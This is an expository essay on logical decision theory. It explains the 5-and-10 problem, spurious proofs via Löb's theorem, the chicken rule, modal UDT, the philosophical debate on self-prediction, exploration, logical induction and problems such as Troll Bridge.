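With first values of 1 and 6, the agent takes the 10 but wrongly concludes that the 5 would yield 1. Suppose that PA refutes taking the 5. The agent then values the 5 at 1 and the 10 at either 6 or 10, both more than 1, so it doesn't take the 5. PA can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem it does refute taking the 5, and the agent values the 5 at 1. The error is harmless because the 5 is the worse bill anyway.

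With first values of 7 and 3, the agent takes the wrong bill, although with 1 and 3 it would take the right one. Giving one action a generous value can therefore do harm if the others don't get one too. In the last row, the result depends on how the actions are numbered. If taking the 5 had the higher number, the 5 would win the tie between the first values and dominate the 10, so the agent would take the 5.

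### Why the agent takes the safe action

The proof uses Löb's theorem twice. Suppose the agent takes aₖ. Since PA is sound, the agent has the correct value uₖ for that action.

First, suppose that aₖ fails to dominate some action aᵢ above it.

1. The agent can't have kept uᵢ for aᵢ, because uᵢ ranks higher than uₖ and the agent would have taken aᵢ. So it kept fᵢ, and fᵢ ranks lower than uₖ.
2. Since aₖ doesn't dominate aᵢ even though uₖ ranks higher than fᵢ, it must be fₖ that ranks lower than fᵢ.
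3. PA proves that the agent keeps fᵢ for aᵢ. It also proves that if it refutes aₖ, the agent keeps fₖ for aₖ. The agent would then prefer aᵢ and wouldn't take aₖ.
4. So PA proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take aₖ, it doesn't take aₖ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take aₖ. But the agent does take it, and PA is sound, so this is impossible.

Suppose that some action aᵢ below aₖ dominates it. If PA refutes aₖ, the agent values aₖ at fₖ and aᵢ at fᵢ or uᵢ. Both fᵢ and uᵢ rank higher than fₖ, so the agent doesn't take aₖ. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves that the agent doesn't take aₖ, which is impossible. So the action the agent takes is safe.

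If aₖ is safe, no other action can be. aₖ dominates every action above it, and an action isn't safe if one below it dominates it. The actions below aₖ aren't safe either, because a safe action has to dominate every action above it and none of them dominates aₖ.

For a longer list of actions, Benson-Tilsen gives a quick way to find the safe one. One action *defeats* another if it dominates it, or if it is above the other and the other doesn't dominate it. We can go through the list once, keeping whichever action defeats the other. Suppose three actions have true values 5, 10 and 20, and first values 3, 8 and 4. The second action defeats the first because it is above the first, and the first action's true value of 5 is less than 8. The second also defeats the third, because 10 and 8 both exceed 4. The agent therefore takes the second action and gets 10, although the third would have given it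 20.

### Only a top value guarantees the best result

If every fᵢ is at least as high as any possible payoff, no worse action can dominate a better one, and the agent takes the action with the highest true value. The agent can ensure this by first trying a made-up payoff of infinity for every action. No action yields infinity, so PA proves that an action does only if PA refutes that action. Trying infinity first therefore amounts to checking whether PA refutes the action, as in the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible payoff, the agent can try that first instead, as the best-first search does.

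By the corollary, no other method works for an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs. Let aᵢ be the action with the lowest-ranking first value, fᵢ, and suppose that some possible payoff y is greater than fᵢ. Some other action aₖ might really yield y, in which case its payoff uₖ ranks higher than fᵢ. Its first value fₖ does too, because fᵢ ranks lowest. So aₖ dominates aᵢ, and the agent won't take aᵢ even if aᵢ yields far more than y.

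This last step needs a possible payoff greater than y. If the list of payoffs is finite, the action with the highest number is a small exception. It can start one step below the top because it wins ties.

The corollary rules out guarantees, but an agent can still do well without one, as it does with first values of 1 and 6. To choose those values, though, the designer would have to know something about the payoffs. In the 5-and-10 problem, any first value of at least 5 for the 10 works if the 10 has the higher number. If the designer doesn't know which action is best, the only protection is to give every action a top value.

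### Judging another program

The proof that the best-first search works depends on the agent judging its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein show what happens if the agent judges another program's actions instead. The program can choose High, Med or Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1, but its code always chooses Low. We use the best-first search to judge which action would be best for this program.

PA proves that the program doesn't choose Med, so by explosion it also proves that choosing Med yields 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best action, although Med actually yields 2. If it checks High first, it returns High, but it would have done so whatever High actually yielded.

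When an agent judges itself, a proof that it won't choose Med leads it to choose Med, so if PA is sound, it contains no such proof. Here the program will choose Low even if the procedure names Med, so naming Med doesn't make the proof false.

This matters if we want a general account of what an agent should have done. *A different angle on UDT* proposes considering a "global" version of UDT, which takes a description of any environment and any agent in it and computes the agent's best strategy. Such a procedure would have to handle agents like Always-Low. One repair is to accept "Med yields 3" only if PA proves the conditional and doesn't refute Med. The procedure then returns 1 for Low and no answer for Med or High. That is better than a wrong answer, but we still don't learn what the program should have done.

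### How good a best-first agent can be

*Modal UDT* is the best-first agent written in provability logic. A problem is a list of formulas that specify which outcome occurs, with a gap for the agent's action. The problem may run the agent, but the agent may refer to the problem only inside a box, the operator that means "it is provable that". This restriction keeps the two from running each other in an endless loop and ensures that every pairing of agent and problem has exactly one result. If no action provably leads to any outcome, modal UDT takes a default action.

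A problem is *provably extensional* if provability logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This formalizes the idea that a fair problem rewards agents for what they do, regardless of how they decided to do it.

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, with φ added to PA, does as well as any agent could. The simplest proof uses a φ that lists the outcome of each action. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, and it can't prove that any action leads to anything better, because PA with a true axiom added is sound. The result is less impressive than it sounds, since φ more or less states the answer.

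*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, suggested by a commenter. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory expressible in the same logic, provided that modal UDT's axioms prove which action the rival takes on the problem and which outcome it gets. Suppose the rival takes action i and gets outcome j. The problem is provably extensional, so modal UDT can prove that it would also get j by taking i. It searches from the best outcome down, so it either stops at this proof or has already found a proof of something at least as good. Because its axioms are sound, it gets the outcome it proved it would get.

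According to a comment on the same post, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found a further simplification. The agent needs only a strong enough statement of consistency, not a special axiom for each problem. The weakest such statement is "PA is consistent". The next is that PA remains consistent when we add the first statement, and so on. Suppose action 1 gets the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 gets it if PA isn't. Modal UDT using PA alone can't prove what either action leads to, so it takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. With "PA is consistent" as an axiom, it proves that action 1 gets the good outcome and takes that action. According to the comment, Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

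### Problems that punish one agent

No single version of modal UDT does best on every fair problem. For any decision theory V in this logic, we can construct an "evil" problem whose payoffs depend on what V would do when facing that same problem. An agent gets 5 for taking the same action as V and 10 for taking the other action. The problem is fair in the sense above because V's action is fixed, so one action gives every agent 5 and the other gives every agent 10. V gets 5, while a trivial program that always takes the other action gets 10.

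This doesn't contradict the optimality result. If V is modal UDT with certain axioms, a version with stronger axioms can prove what V does, take the other action and get 10. The stronger version has its own evil problem, which a still stronger version can solve. So for each fair problem, some version does as well as possible, but no single version does so on all of them.

I'd be wrong to read V's loss simply as a mistake, because V couldn't have got more by choosing differently.

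V would still have got 5 if it had taken the other action, because its choice would then have been compared with that action instead. V does worse than other agents, but it has no better option.

The optimality result covers Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's code, but not problems where the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. For example, an agent might face two problems, each with actions a and b. It gets the good outcome in the first if PA proves that it takes a, and in the second if PA proves that it takes b. A program that always takes a succeeds in the first problem, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second, but no agent in this logic can succeed in both.

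To see why, suppose PA were inconsistent. It would then prove everything, so every question the agent asked about provability would get the answer yes, and the agent would take the same action in both problems. PA can prove this implication. So if PA also proved that the agent takes a in the first problem and b in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA can't do. The agent therefore fails in at least one of the two problems, and giving it stronger axioms doesn't help.

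### Whether the agent sabotages its self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen proves that a top first value is the only guarantee, but finds the strategy unappealing because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". An agent able to rewrite its own code also might not keep the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen takes the corollary as weak evidence that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have no alternative. The evidence is weak because the corollary covers only agents that compare material conditionals and know the order of their own search. An agent with a better kind of conditional might not need to hide its choice from itself.

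The agent gives up less self-knowledge than the complaint suggests. It can't prove which action it takes, but it can still prove what each action would lead to. Nesov points out that to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", which it can do without proving that it will cooperate. What the agent can't prove also depends on its axioms. According to the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can probably prove that the PA-based agent takes one box. An agent with a limited search has to avoid predicting its choice only until it has chosen.

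Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean making it unpredictable by itself but predictable given one's action. If so, an agent might apply the chicken rule to more than its own choice. Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor, learn the prediction, and take both boxes regardless, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. In Nesov's proposal, the predictor predicts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box, and the agent takes both boxes if it proves early in its search that the predictor predicts one-boxing. A sound agent can't find that proof, because the prediction would then be wrong. This might make the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyse. Nesov left open whether the plan works, and Wei Dai, who first formulated UDT, asked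 how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection to the chicken rule, which it calls "a hack". Imagine an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From scans of its brain, we might prove that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will take the 5. We could also prove that if it took the 10, it would have pictured 10. Taking the 10 then implies a contradiction, from which any payoff can be proved. The post argues that the chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent has proved only what it will picture, not which action it will take. It makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the picture.

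This doesn't work against an agent with a halting oracle. If PA proves that the agent doesn't picture 10, and that taking the 10 requires picturing 10, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the 10. The oracle detects any proof that exists, so the rule applies. An agent with a limited search could miss this proof, but it is only slightly longer than the other two combined, so a search with a large enough margin would find it.

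The post's broader complaint is harder to answer. The chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction, but it doesn't define what would happen if the agent took an action it doesn't take. The agent relies instead on whatever the axioms prove about that action, and in Troll Bridge and a counterexample by Fallenstein, this leads it to reject the better option.

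## Keeping every action possible

Ranking an impossible action as worst or best applies only once an agent has ruled the action out. Some philosophers think an agent that is still deciding should not have ruled out any action. Someone who is already certain of taking the 5 is no longer choosing between the bills, so on this view the mistake was letting the agent predict its own choice. An agent could avoid the problem by having no probabilities for its own acts, by sometimes acting at random, by remaining unsure what its own code outputs, or by asking what a different program would get in its place.

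### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates a weak thesis, that an agent doesn't give any of its options probability 0 or 1 while it is choosing, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would be enough to avoid dividing by zero, but Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong one.

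*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) bases its argument on bets. Suppose an agent prefers the 10 to the 5 and is offered a bet that pays 100 dollars if it takes the 10. It can accept the bet and take the 10 in a single decision, so it should be willing to pay any price up to 100 dollars for the bet. If we measure an agent's probabilities by the prices it will pay for bets, its probability of taking the 10 is 1. It is then certain that it won't take the 5, and Levi doesn't count an action as an option if the agent is certain it won't take it. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the only options left are those the rules of rational choice permit, and the rules never exclude anything. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice" and avoids it by denying the agent these probabilities. Levi thinks an agent can have them without being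 inconsistent but can't use them to work out the value of its options.

Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt that the lane change will happen. Likewise, an agent that has some doubt that it will take the 10 dollars shouldn't pay 100 dollars for a bet that returns at most 100. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both actions, so this doubt cannot arise.

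Rabinowicz objects more generally that offering someone a bet on their own act changes their reasons for acting, so the bet can't measure how likely the act was before the offer. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Such cases suggest that betting prices are sometimes a poor measure of probability, which would undermine the first step of Levi's argument.

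Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could measure these probabilities. The agent agrees to a price C for a bet that pays S if it takes the 10, without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. If P is its probability of taking the 10, buying is worth PS − C and selling is worth C − PS. One of these is negative unless C = PS, so an agent that guards against the worse case accepts only that price. If it accepts a price of 30 for a stake of 100, its probability is 0.3. Since it has no idea which side it will be on, the bet gives it no new reason to take either bill. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain, so the bet mainly shows that the probabilities make sense.

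Spohn also argued, more simply, that agents rank their acts by what the acts would lead to, without using the probabilities of the acts themselves, so there is no reason to suppose that agents have such probabilities. Rabinowicz answers that these probabilities can save effort, since there is little point in thinking hard about an option one will almost certainly reject. They also help explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a man must go to one of two cities, and Death is probably waiting in whichever one he was going to choose. As he leans towards one city, he has more reason to expect Death there, so he leans towards the other. Hájek adds that evidential decision theory, taken at face value, needs these probabilities because its formula divides by P(a).

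The strong thesis also forbids more than it first appears to. For any event E that depends on whether the agent does a, Rabinowicz points out that

P(a) = [P(E) − P(E | not a)] / [P(E | a) − P(E | not a)]

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The second box is then full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability 0.7, its probability of taking one box must be (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. An agent without probabilities for its own acts therefore can't have a probability for what is in the box. Hájek makes the same point about a twin who is sure to choose as you do. If you have no probability for your own choice, you can't have one for the twin's. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence of the thesis that agents have no probabilities for their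 own acts, but it leaves the agent with no opinion about what these problems ask it to consider.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, argues that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own decisions. As an agent comes to see an option as better, it becomes more confident that it will decide on that option, and once it is certain, it has decided. Believing that it will decide on an act helps bring the decision about, so the belief provides evidence for itself and isn't wishful thinking.

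The proof that A takes the 5 is also self-fulfilling, so Joyce's account needs something to keep an agent from acting on it. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes the rule Joyce relies on, that an act's probability must not be used to calculate the value of that act or any other. Joyce considers the reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" always fallacious. The agent in Benson-Tilsen's derivation breaks this rule because it uses a proof that it takes the 5 to value the 10 at 0. But the rule doesn't specify which proofs a proof-based agent should ignore. The spurious conditional looks like any other statement about payoffs, and the prediction that the agent takes the 5 appears only in the conditional's proof.

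Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. Levi's side calls the state that builds up during deliberation an intention, while Joyce calls it a special kind of belief. Both sides agree that a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do. Vavova, replying to Hájek, also treats the view as a claim about evidence, namely that it is irrational to take predictions of your own choice into account while you are making it. This is more plausible than the claim that you can't make such predictions, and it is close to Joyce's rule.

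More recent writers are more accepting of self-prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses Newcomb's problem for people whose evidence can include how their own deliberation is going, such as an initial inclination to take one box. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, goes further and argues that one can be certain of a choice and still have to make it. Suppose a friend who knows you well tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe it. You still have to decide, because you haven't yet seen your reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come round to the idea, your trust in the prediction grows. Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking that nothing you do will affect it. If someone has a 30% chance of developing a genetic disease and can't change that chance, they have nothing to decide, even though the outcome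 is uncertain.

This is a good reply to the claim that certainty makes choice impossible. But the people in these cases are certain of doing what they have good reason to do, whereas A is certain of taking the wrong bill. Hieronymi also says that these people need not seriously imagine the alternative, just as someone who works out that twice two is four need not imagine that it isn't. An agent that compares payoffs, however, does need a value for the alternative.

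Leaving A without a probability for its act wouldn't supply that value either, because A would still need to know what to expect if it took the 10. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, held that we can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's beliefs can have gaps of this kind as long as we could fill them in consistently. If A knows the code of U, it gives probability 0 to "A takes the 10 and gets 0". So if we fill in any positive probability for taking the 10, that action must be worth 10, which is correct. But once A has proved that it takes the 5, we can no longer consistently fill in a positive probability. Under the strong thesis, A should not reach that point, but it needs some way to avoid it, such as the chicken rule or a random choice.

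### Taking each action at random now and then

Suppose that A takes each bill with a probability of at least e, whatever it concludes. If it has settled on the 5, it takes the 10 with probability e, and it gets 10 whenever it does. Its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is therefore

10 × e / e = 10

This holds however small e is, as long as it isn't zero. A then sees that the 10 is better and switches. It still takes the 5 with probability e, so it averages 10 − 5e, or 9.95 when e is 1%. The protection therefore costs 5 cents a round. Hájek describes a similar device from game theory, the "trembling hand" equilibrium, in which every player has a very small chance of making any move by accident.

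Acting at random also keeps Löb's theorem from applying, because finding a proof no longer makes its conclusion true, as a commenter shows under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*. Suppose A finds a proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. It takes the 5 with probability 1 − e and the 10 with probability e. If the proof were right, A would average 5 − 5e, but it actually averages 5 + 5e. With e at 1%, those averages are 4.95 and 5.05.

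Garrabrant's first objection is that some experiments can't be undone. An agent that tries everything will eventually try switching itself off. It could instead explore very rarely and otherwise learn by simulating worlds in which its random draw came out differently. But this works only if nothing else in its environment learns from those simulated worlds. The commenter suggests making e infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent never explores but still doesn't divide by zero.

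According to Garrabrant, giving an agent private random bits that affect nothing but its own action in effect gives it causal counterfactuals. This matters in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees everything about the agent except its random draws. An agent that normally takes both boxes finds the second one empty, so it gets 1,000 when it takes both and nothing when it randomly takes only the second. An agent that normally takes only the second box gets 1,000,000, or 1,001,000 when it randomly takes both. Either way, the agent learns that taking both boxes pays 1,000 more. It ends up taking both whenever it isn't exploring, and usually gets 1,000.

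An agent that chooses at random also has to value the probabilities it doesn't choose. Garrabrant's example is a game in which the agent and a predictor each show one side of a penny, and the agent wins if the sides match. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of showing heads, but not how the draw comes out. The predictor shows heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. At p = 0.1, the agent wins whenever it shows heads and loses whenever it shows tails. It might conclude that showing heads every time would always win, but at p = 1 the predictor shows tails and the agent always loses. The agent's chance of winning is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2. The agent doesn't learn this from playing at p = 0.1, because the predictor's choice depends on p.

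A spurious proof about a copy can also mislead an agent. In another of Garrabrant's examples, two identical agents each face the 5-and-10 problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each agent ignores proofs about its own choice, since there is always a chance that it will do something else. But it can still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the 5, and then taking the 10 looks worthless. The commenter replies that the twin has a random element too, so neither agent can prove that they will match. If each takes the 10 with probability 1 − e, they average 10(1 − e)² + 5e², which is close to 10 when e is small. This reply assumes that the twins' random draws are independent. If both run the same deterministic program and get their "random" numbers from it, they are certain to match.

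### When only a fault takes the better action

Every computer also has some randomness that nobody designed, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory and make it do something its program would never choose. No action therefore has a probability of exactly zero, even for an agent that doesn't explore. The *cosmic-ray problem* is that the agent can still give a badly wrong value to an action that only such an error makes possible, so this randomness doesn't replace exploration.

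Suppose that A always settles on the 5 and takes the 10 only when a cosmic ray interferes, doing 8 dollars' worth of damage. A's expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is then 10 − 8 = 2 dollars. That figure is correct, but only because A takes the 10 only when its hardware fails. If A took the 10 on purpose, it would get 10 dollars. Because A values taking the 10 at 2 dollars, it keeps choosing the 5, and so it still takes the 10 only when a fault occurs.

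Deliberate exploration helps if it is common enough. Let f be the probability that a fault makes A take the 10. If A also explores by taking the 10 with probability e, then its value for the 10 is

(10e + 2f) / (e + f)

This is more than 5 only if e is more than 0.6f. A designer who makes e very small to save money could bring the problem back, and an infinitesimal e is too small whenever faults have any positive real probability. The agent could look only at the runs in which its random draw told it to explore. It would then learn what the 10 pays when it takes it because of a random draw. As Garrabrant notes, this can differ from what the 10 pays when the agent takes it because it is the better choice. This difference defeats exploration in the Troll Bridge problem.

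Wolfgang Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020) describes a case with the same structure but the opposite error. You get a reward for closing your eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you decide to keep them open. If they close anyway, it will probably be by accident, so closing them has a high expected value. But if you acted on that value, you would be closing them intentionally and would be punished. Schwarz concludes that "closing your eyes" is too vague a description to count as an option.

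The same fix does not work for A. If A valued "taking the 10 on purpose" instead of "taking the 10", the cosmic ray would have no effect on the value. But A never takes the 10 on purpose, so that action has probability zero, and A would again be dividing zero by zero.

### Uncertainty about one's own program

People don't usually need random draws to be unsure what they will do, because working out the best option takes time. Hájek argues against Levi that you can be certain you will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. An ideal reasoner that saw every consequence of its beliefs would have nothing to deliberate about. So perhaps impossible actions are a problem only for ideal reasoners, and an agent with limited time could give "A takes the 10" a probability between 0 and 1.

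*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market. A contract on a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the sentence's current probability. Simple programs called traders buy and sell these contracts while a theorem prover slowly settles which sentences are true. The method sets prices so that no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 0.5 for distant digits, a trader could make money by selling, so the price moves towards 0.1 until somebody has had time to calculate the digit. In the long run, the price of every provable sentence approaches 1 and the price of every refutable one approaches 0.

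An agent could use these prices to value taking the 10, by dividing the price of "A takes the 10 and gets 10" by the price of "A takes the 10". But suppose the market has become confident that A takes the 5. "A takes the 10" might then cost 0.001, and so might "A takes the 10 and gets 0". The second price is too high, since the code of U rules that sentence out, but a trader could make only a tenth of a cent by correcting it. Dividing the second price by the first, the agent would conclude with probability 1 that taking the 10 pays nothing.

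This can continue indefinitely if A is less and less likely to take the 10. A trader who knows what the 10 pays can bet on its payoff, with the bet cancelled if A takes the 5. But if A faces the problem every day and takes the 10 with probability 1/2^n on day n, it will take the 10 only once on average, even if it runs forever, so the trader has little chance to profit from the market's mistake. If A explores with probability 1/n on day n instead, the expected number of times it takes the 10 grows without limit. The trader's bets then keep paying off, and the market has to correct its prices. An agent that is uncertain about logic therefore still needs to explore.

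Idealised learning agents face a similar difficulty. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy even while choosing its moves. It combines a model of its environment with a model of itself instead of searching through possible plans. It reasons about its next step either causally or evidentially, depending on how we define the value of a move, so its uncertainty about itself doesn't settle which to use. Meulemans and colleagues show that their self-predicting agents make consistent predictions of one another if each initially assigns some probability to the truth. But agents can predict one another correctly and still be wrong about what would follow a move that none of them makes.

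### Testing promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking for the value of an action the agent doesn't take. Their theory is about an agent that faces a long series of decisions and isn't assumed to know every logical truth. The agent considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. To count as rational, the agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards promised. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent with limited computing power can meet this standard.

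Suppose that A faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and has come to believe that the 10 pays nothing. One of the hypotheses is that A will get 10 dollars if it takes the 10. That is more than the 5 dollars A has been getting, so A must test the hypothesis by taking the 10, and it gets 10 dollars. A can't keep its belief even if it has a proof that the 10 would pay nothing, because only the rewards that A actually receives count for or against a hypothesis.

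Some hypotheses predict rewards that A won't receive, such as 20 dollars for taking the 5. Each time A tests this one, it gets 5 dollars instead of 10, but it can run the tests less and less often. If A runs them on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, it runs only six in the first 100,000 days and loses 30 dollars in all. An agent that explores at a fixed rate of 1% would lose about 5,000 dollars over the same period.

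The theory offers little guidance on a decision the agent faces only once, and testing an option, like any experiment, can have irreversible effects. A predictor may also treat an agent that is testing an option differently from one that has adopted it, which would make the test result misleading. The theory replaces the question of what would happen in an impossible case with the question of what did happen in similar ones, so the agent must already have met similar cases.

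### Asking what a different program would get

In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, another commenter asks why an agent that knows its own action would reason about doing something else. The commenter suggests it would instead think about someone almost like itself, but different enough to make the other choice. Garrabrant agrees, but asks how to do that.

The simplest way to keep every action possible is to replace A in U with another program, as Benson-Tilsen considered. The substitute can copy A in everything except the present choice. It actually takes the 10, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply, and A gets the right values as long as the payoff depends only on the action.

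But suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem has already read A's original code. Replacing A at the moment of choice doesn't change what the predictor read, so the second box holds the same amount whichever substitute we try. Taking both boxes then always looks 1,000 better. The method gives the same answer here as causal decision theory, and it defects against a twin for the same reason.

We could also replace the program that the predictor reads, but this can cause a different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the other player might read A's code and cooperate only if A would cooperate with it but defect against a program that always defects. Neither a program that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets this condition. If A considers only these two substitutes, it finds that it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects. A program that met the condition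 would have got 2. The substitution fails because it removes the reasoning that the other player rewards.

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes a more careful substitution called a *raw counterfactual*. This is a complete and consistent world in which a different agent acts and the predictor has predicted that agent. Leong objects to imagining that someone who has been a defector all along "magically" cooperates at the last moment. To find several consistent worlds, we may have to forget some of what we know about the actual agent. In the 5-and-10 problem, A forgets everything about itself except that it takes the 5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the 10 without needing to explore. Leong regards proof-based methods such as the chicken rule as tricks that let an agent act as if it had forgotten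 this information.

Leong also applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million therefore knows that it will take only that box, because taking both would contradict what it sees. Leong has the agent forget both its choice and that the box is full. It can then compare agents that take one box, who get 1,000,000, with agents that take both, who find the second box empty and get 1,000.

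Forgetting too much can also lead to mistakes. Suppose that agents who take one box then choose between 1,000 and 2,000, while agents who take both boxes then choose between 0 and 10 million. If the agent forgets that it prefers more money to less, it can't tell what it would choose second, so it can't value the first choice. Leong solves this by comparing whole plans. The best plan that starts with one box pays 1,002,000, and the best that starts with both pays 10,001,000, so the agent should take both.

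Leong's method avoids the mistake of changing only the final choice, because the substitute replaces the agent wherever the predictor or a copy depends on it. But the method needs a rule for what depends on the agent and how similar the substitute must be. Leong describes the substitute as a program that gives the other answer and has "certain as of yet unstated similarities" to the original. Almost any similarities are enough in the 5-and-10 problem, but against a player that reads the agent's code, the choice of similarities determines whether the agent gets 1 or 2.

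## When taking an action would show that the agent's reasoning is faulty

The chicken rule stops an agent from proving that it won't take an action, and exploration makes it try every action occasionally. The agent still has to predict what each action would lead to, and it may do this by working out why it would have taken that action. If the only explanation is faulty reasoning, it will expect whatever happens to agents whose reasoning is faulty. Benja Fallenstein and Sam Eisenstat each found problems in which an agent rejects the better option for this reason. Researchers disagree about whether an agent may treat its own action as evidence about the reasoning that led to it.

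### Fallenstein's problem

Fallenstein's problem is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays 0. (Fallenstein speaks only of a best, a middle and a worst outcome, so these amounts are illustrative.)

If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent won't take an action the agent takes. So every program that takes action 1 gets 10, including one whose only instruction is to take action 1. But modal UDT, the best-first agent written in provability logic, takes action 2 and gets 5.

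Modal UDT tries to prove four sentences in order: "action 1 yields 10", "action 2 yields 10", "action 1 yields 5" and "action 2 yields 5". It takes the action named in the first one it can prove. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1".

1. Suppose that PA proves S. Then PA also proves that action 1 pays 0, because action 1 pays 0 whenever PA proves that the agent doesn't take it.
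2. Suppose too that the agent takes action 1. The sentence "action 2 pays 5" is easy to prove, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent must therefore have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or that it pays 5.
3. Action 1 can't pay two different amounts, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

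PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0. If the agent took action 1 anyway, S would imply that PA proves the agent doesn't take it, and PA would be unsound. So the agent takes action 2.

If PA is sound, the top-value rule prevents PA from refuting action 1, so the agent avoids the mistake A made in the 5-and-10 problem. But the agent still ends up with a bad conditional.

Fallenstein explains this using *models* of PA, which are structures in which all of its axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. PA is consistent but can't prove it, so there are also strange models in which the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true. Modal UDT in effect treats each model as a possible world. It assigns action 1 a value of 0 if action 1 yields 0 in every model where the agent takes it. The agent does take action 1 in some models, but in all of them "PA proves that the agent doesn't take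 action 1" is true, and the agent takes action 1 only because that is how it responds to such a proof. Action 1 yields 0 in exactly these models.

An agent that faces its own "evil" problem couldn't have got more by choosing differently, but modal UDT could have got 10 here. It also gets no warning that anything is wrong, because it proves exactly one payoff for each action, which normally means its conclusions are reliable. Its ignorance would be plain if it couldn't prove a payoff for either action. The optimality result for modal UDT doesn't apply, because PA can't prove that any two agents that take action 1 get the same payoff. The argument needs the agent and the problem to use the same axioms, but Fallenstein notes that we could write a matching problem for an agent with stronger axioms.

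### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's problem is better known, partly because of the story Abram Demski tells in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

In the purely logical version, crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and not crossing yields 0. The agent searches for proofs about what its actions yield, starting with the best outcome. It crosses only if PA proves either that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0. Since PA is consistent, a program that simply crossed would get 10.

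Now let S be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or 0. PA also proves S, so it proves two different payoffs for crossing, and hence that the agent doesn't cross.
3. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing pays 10. It also proves that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
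4. PA has proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, the agent can't also prove that crossing yields more, so it doesn't cross and gets 0.

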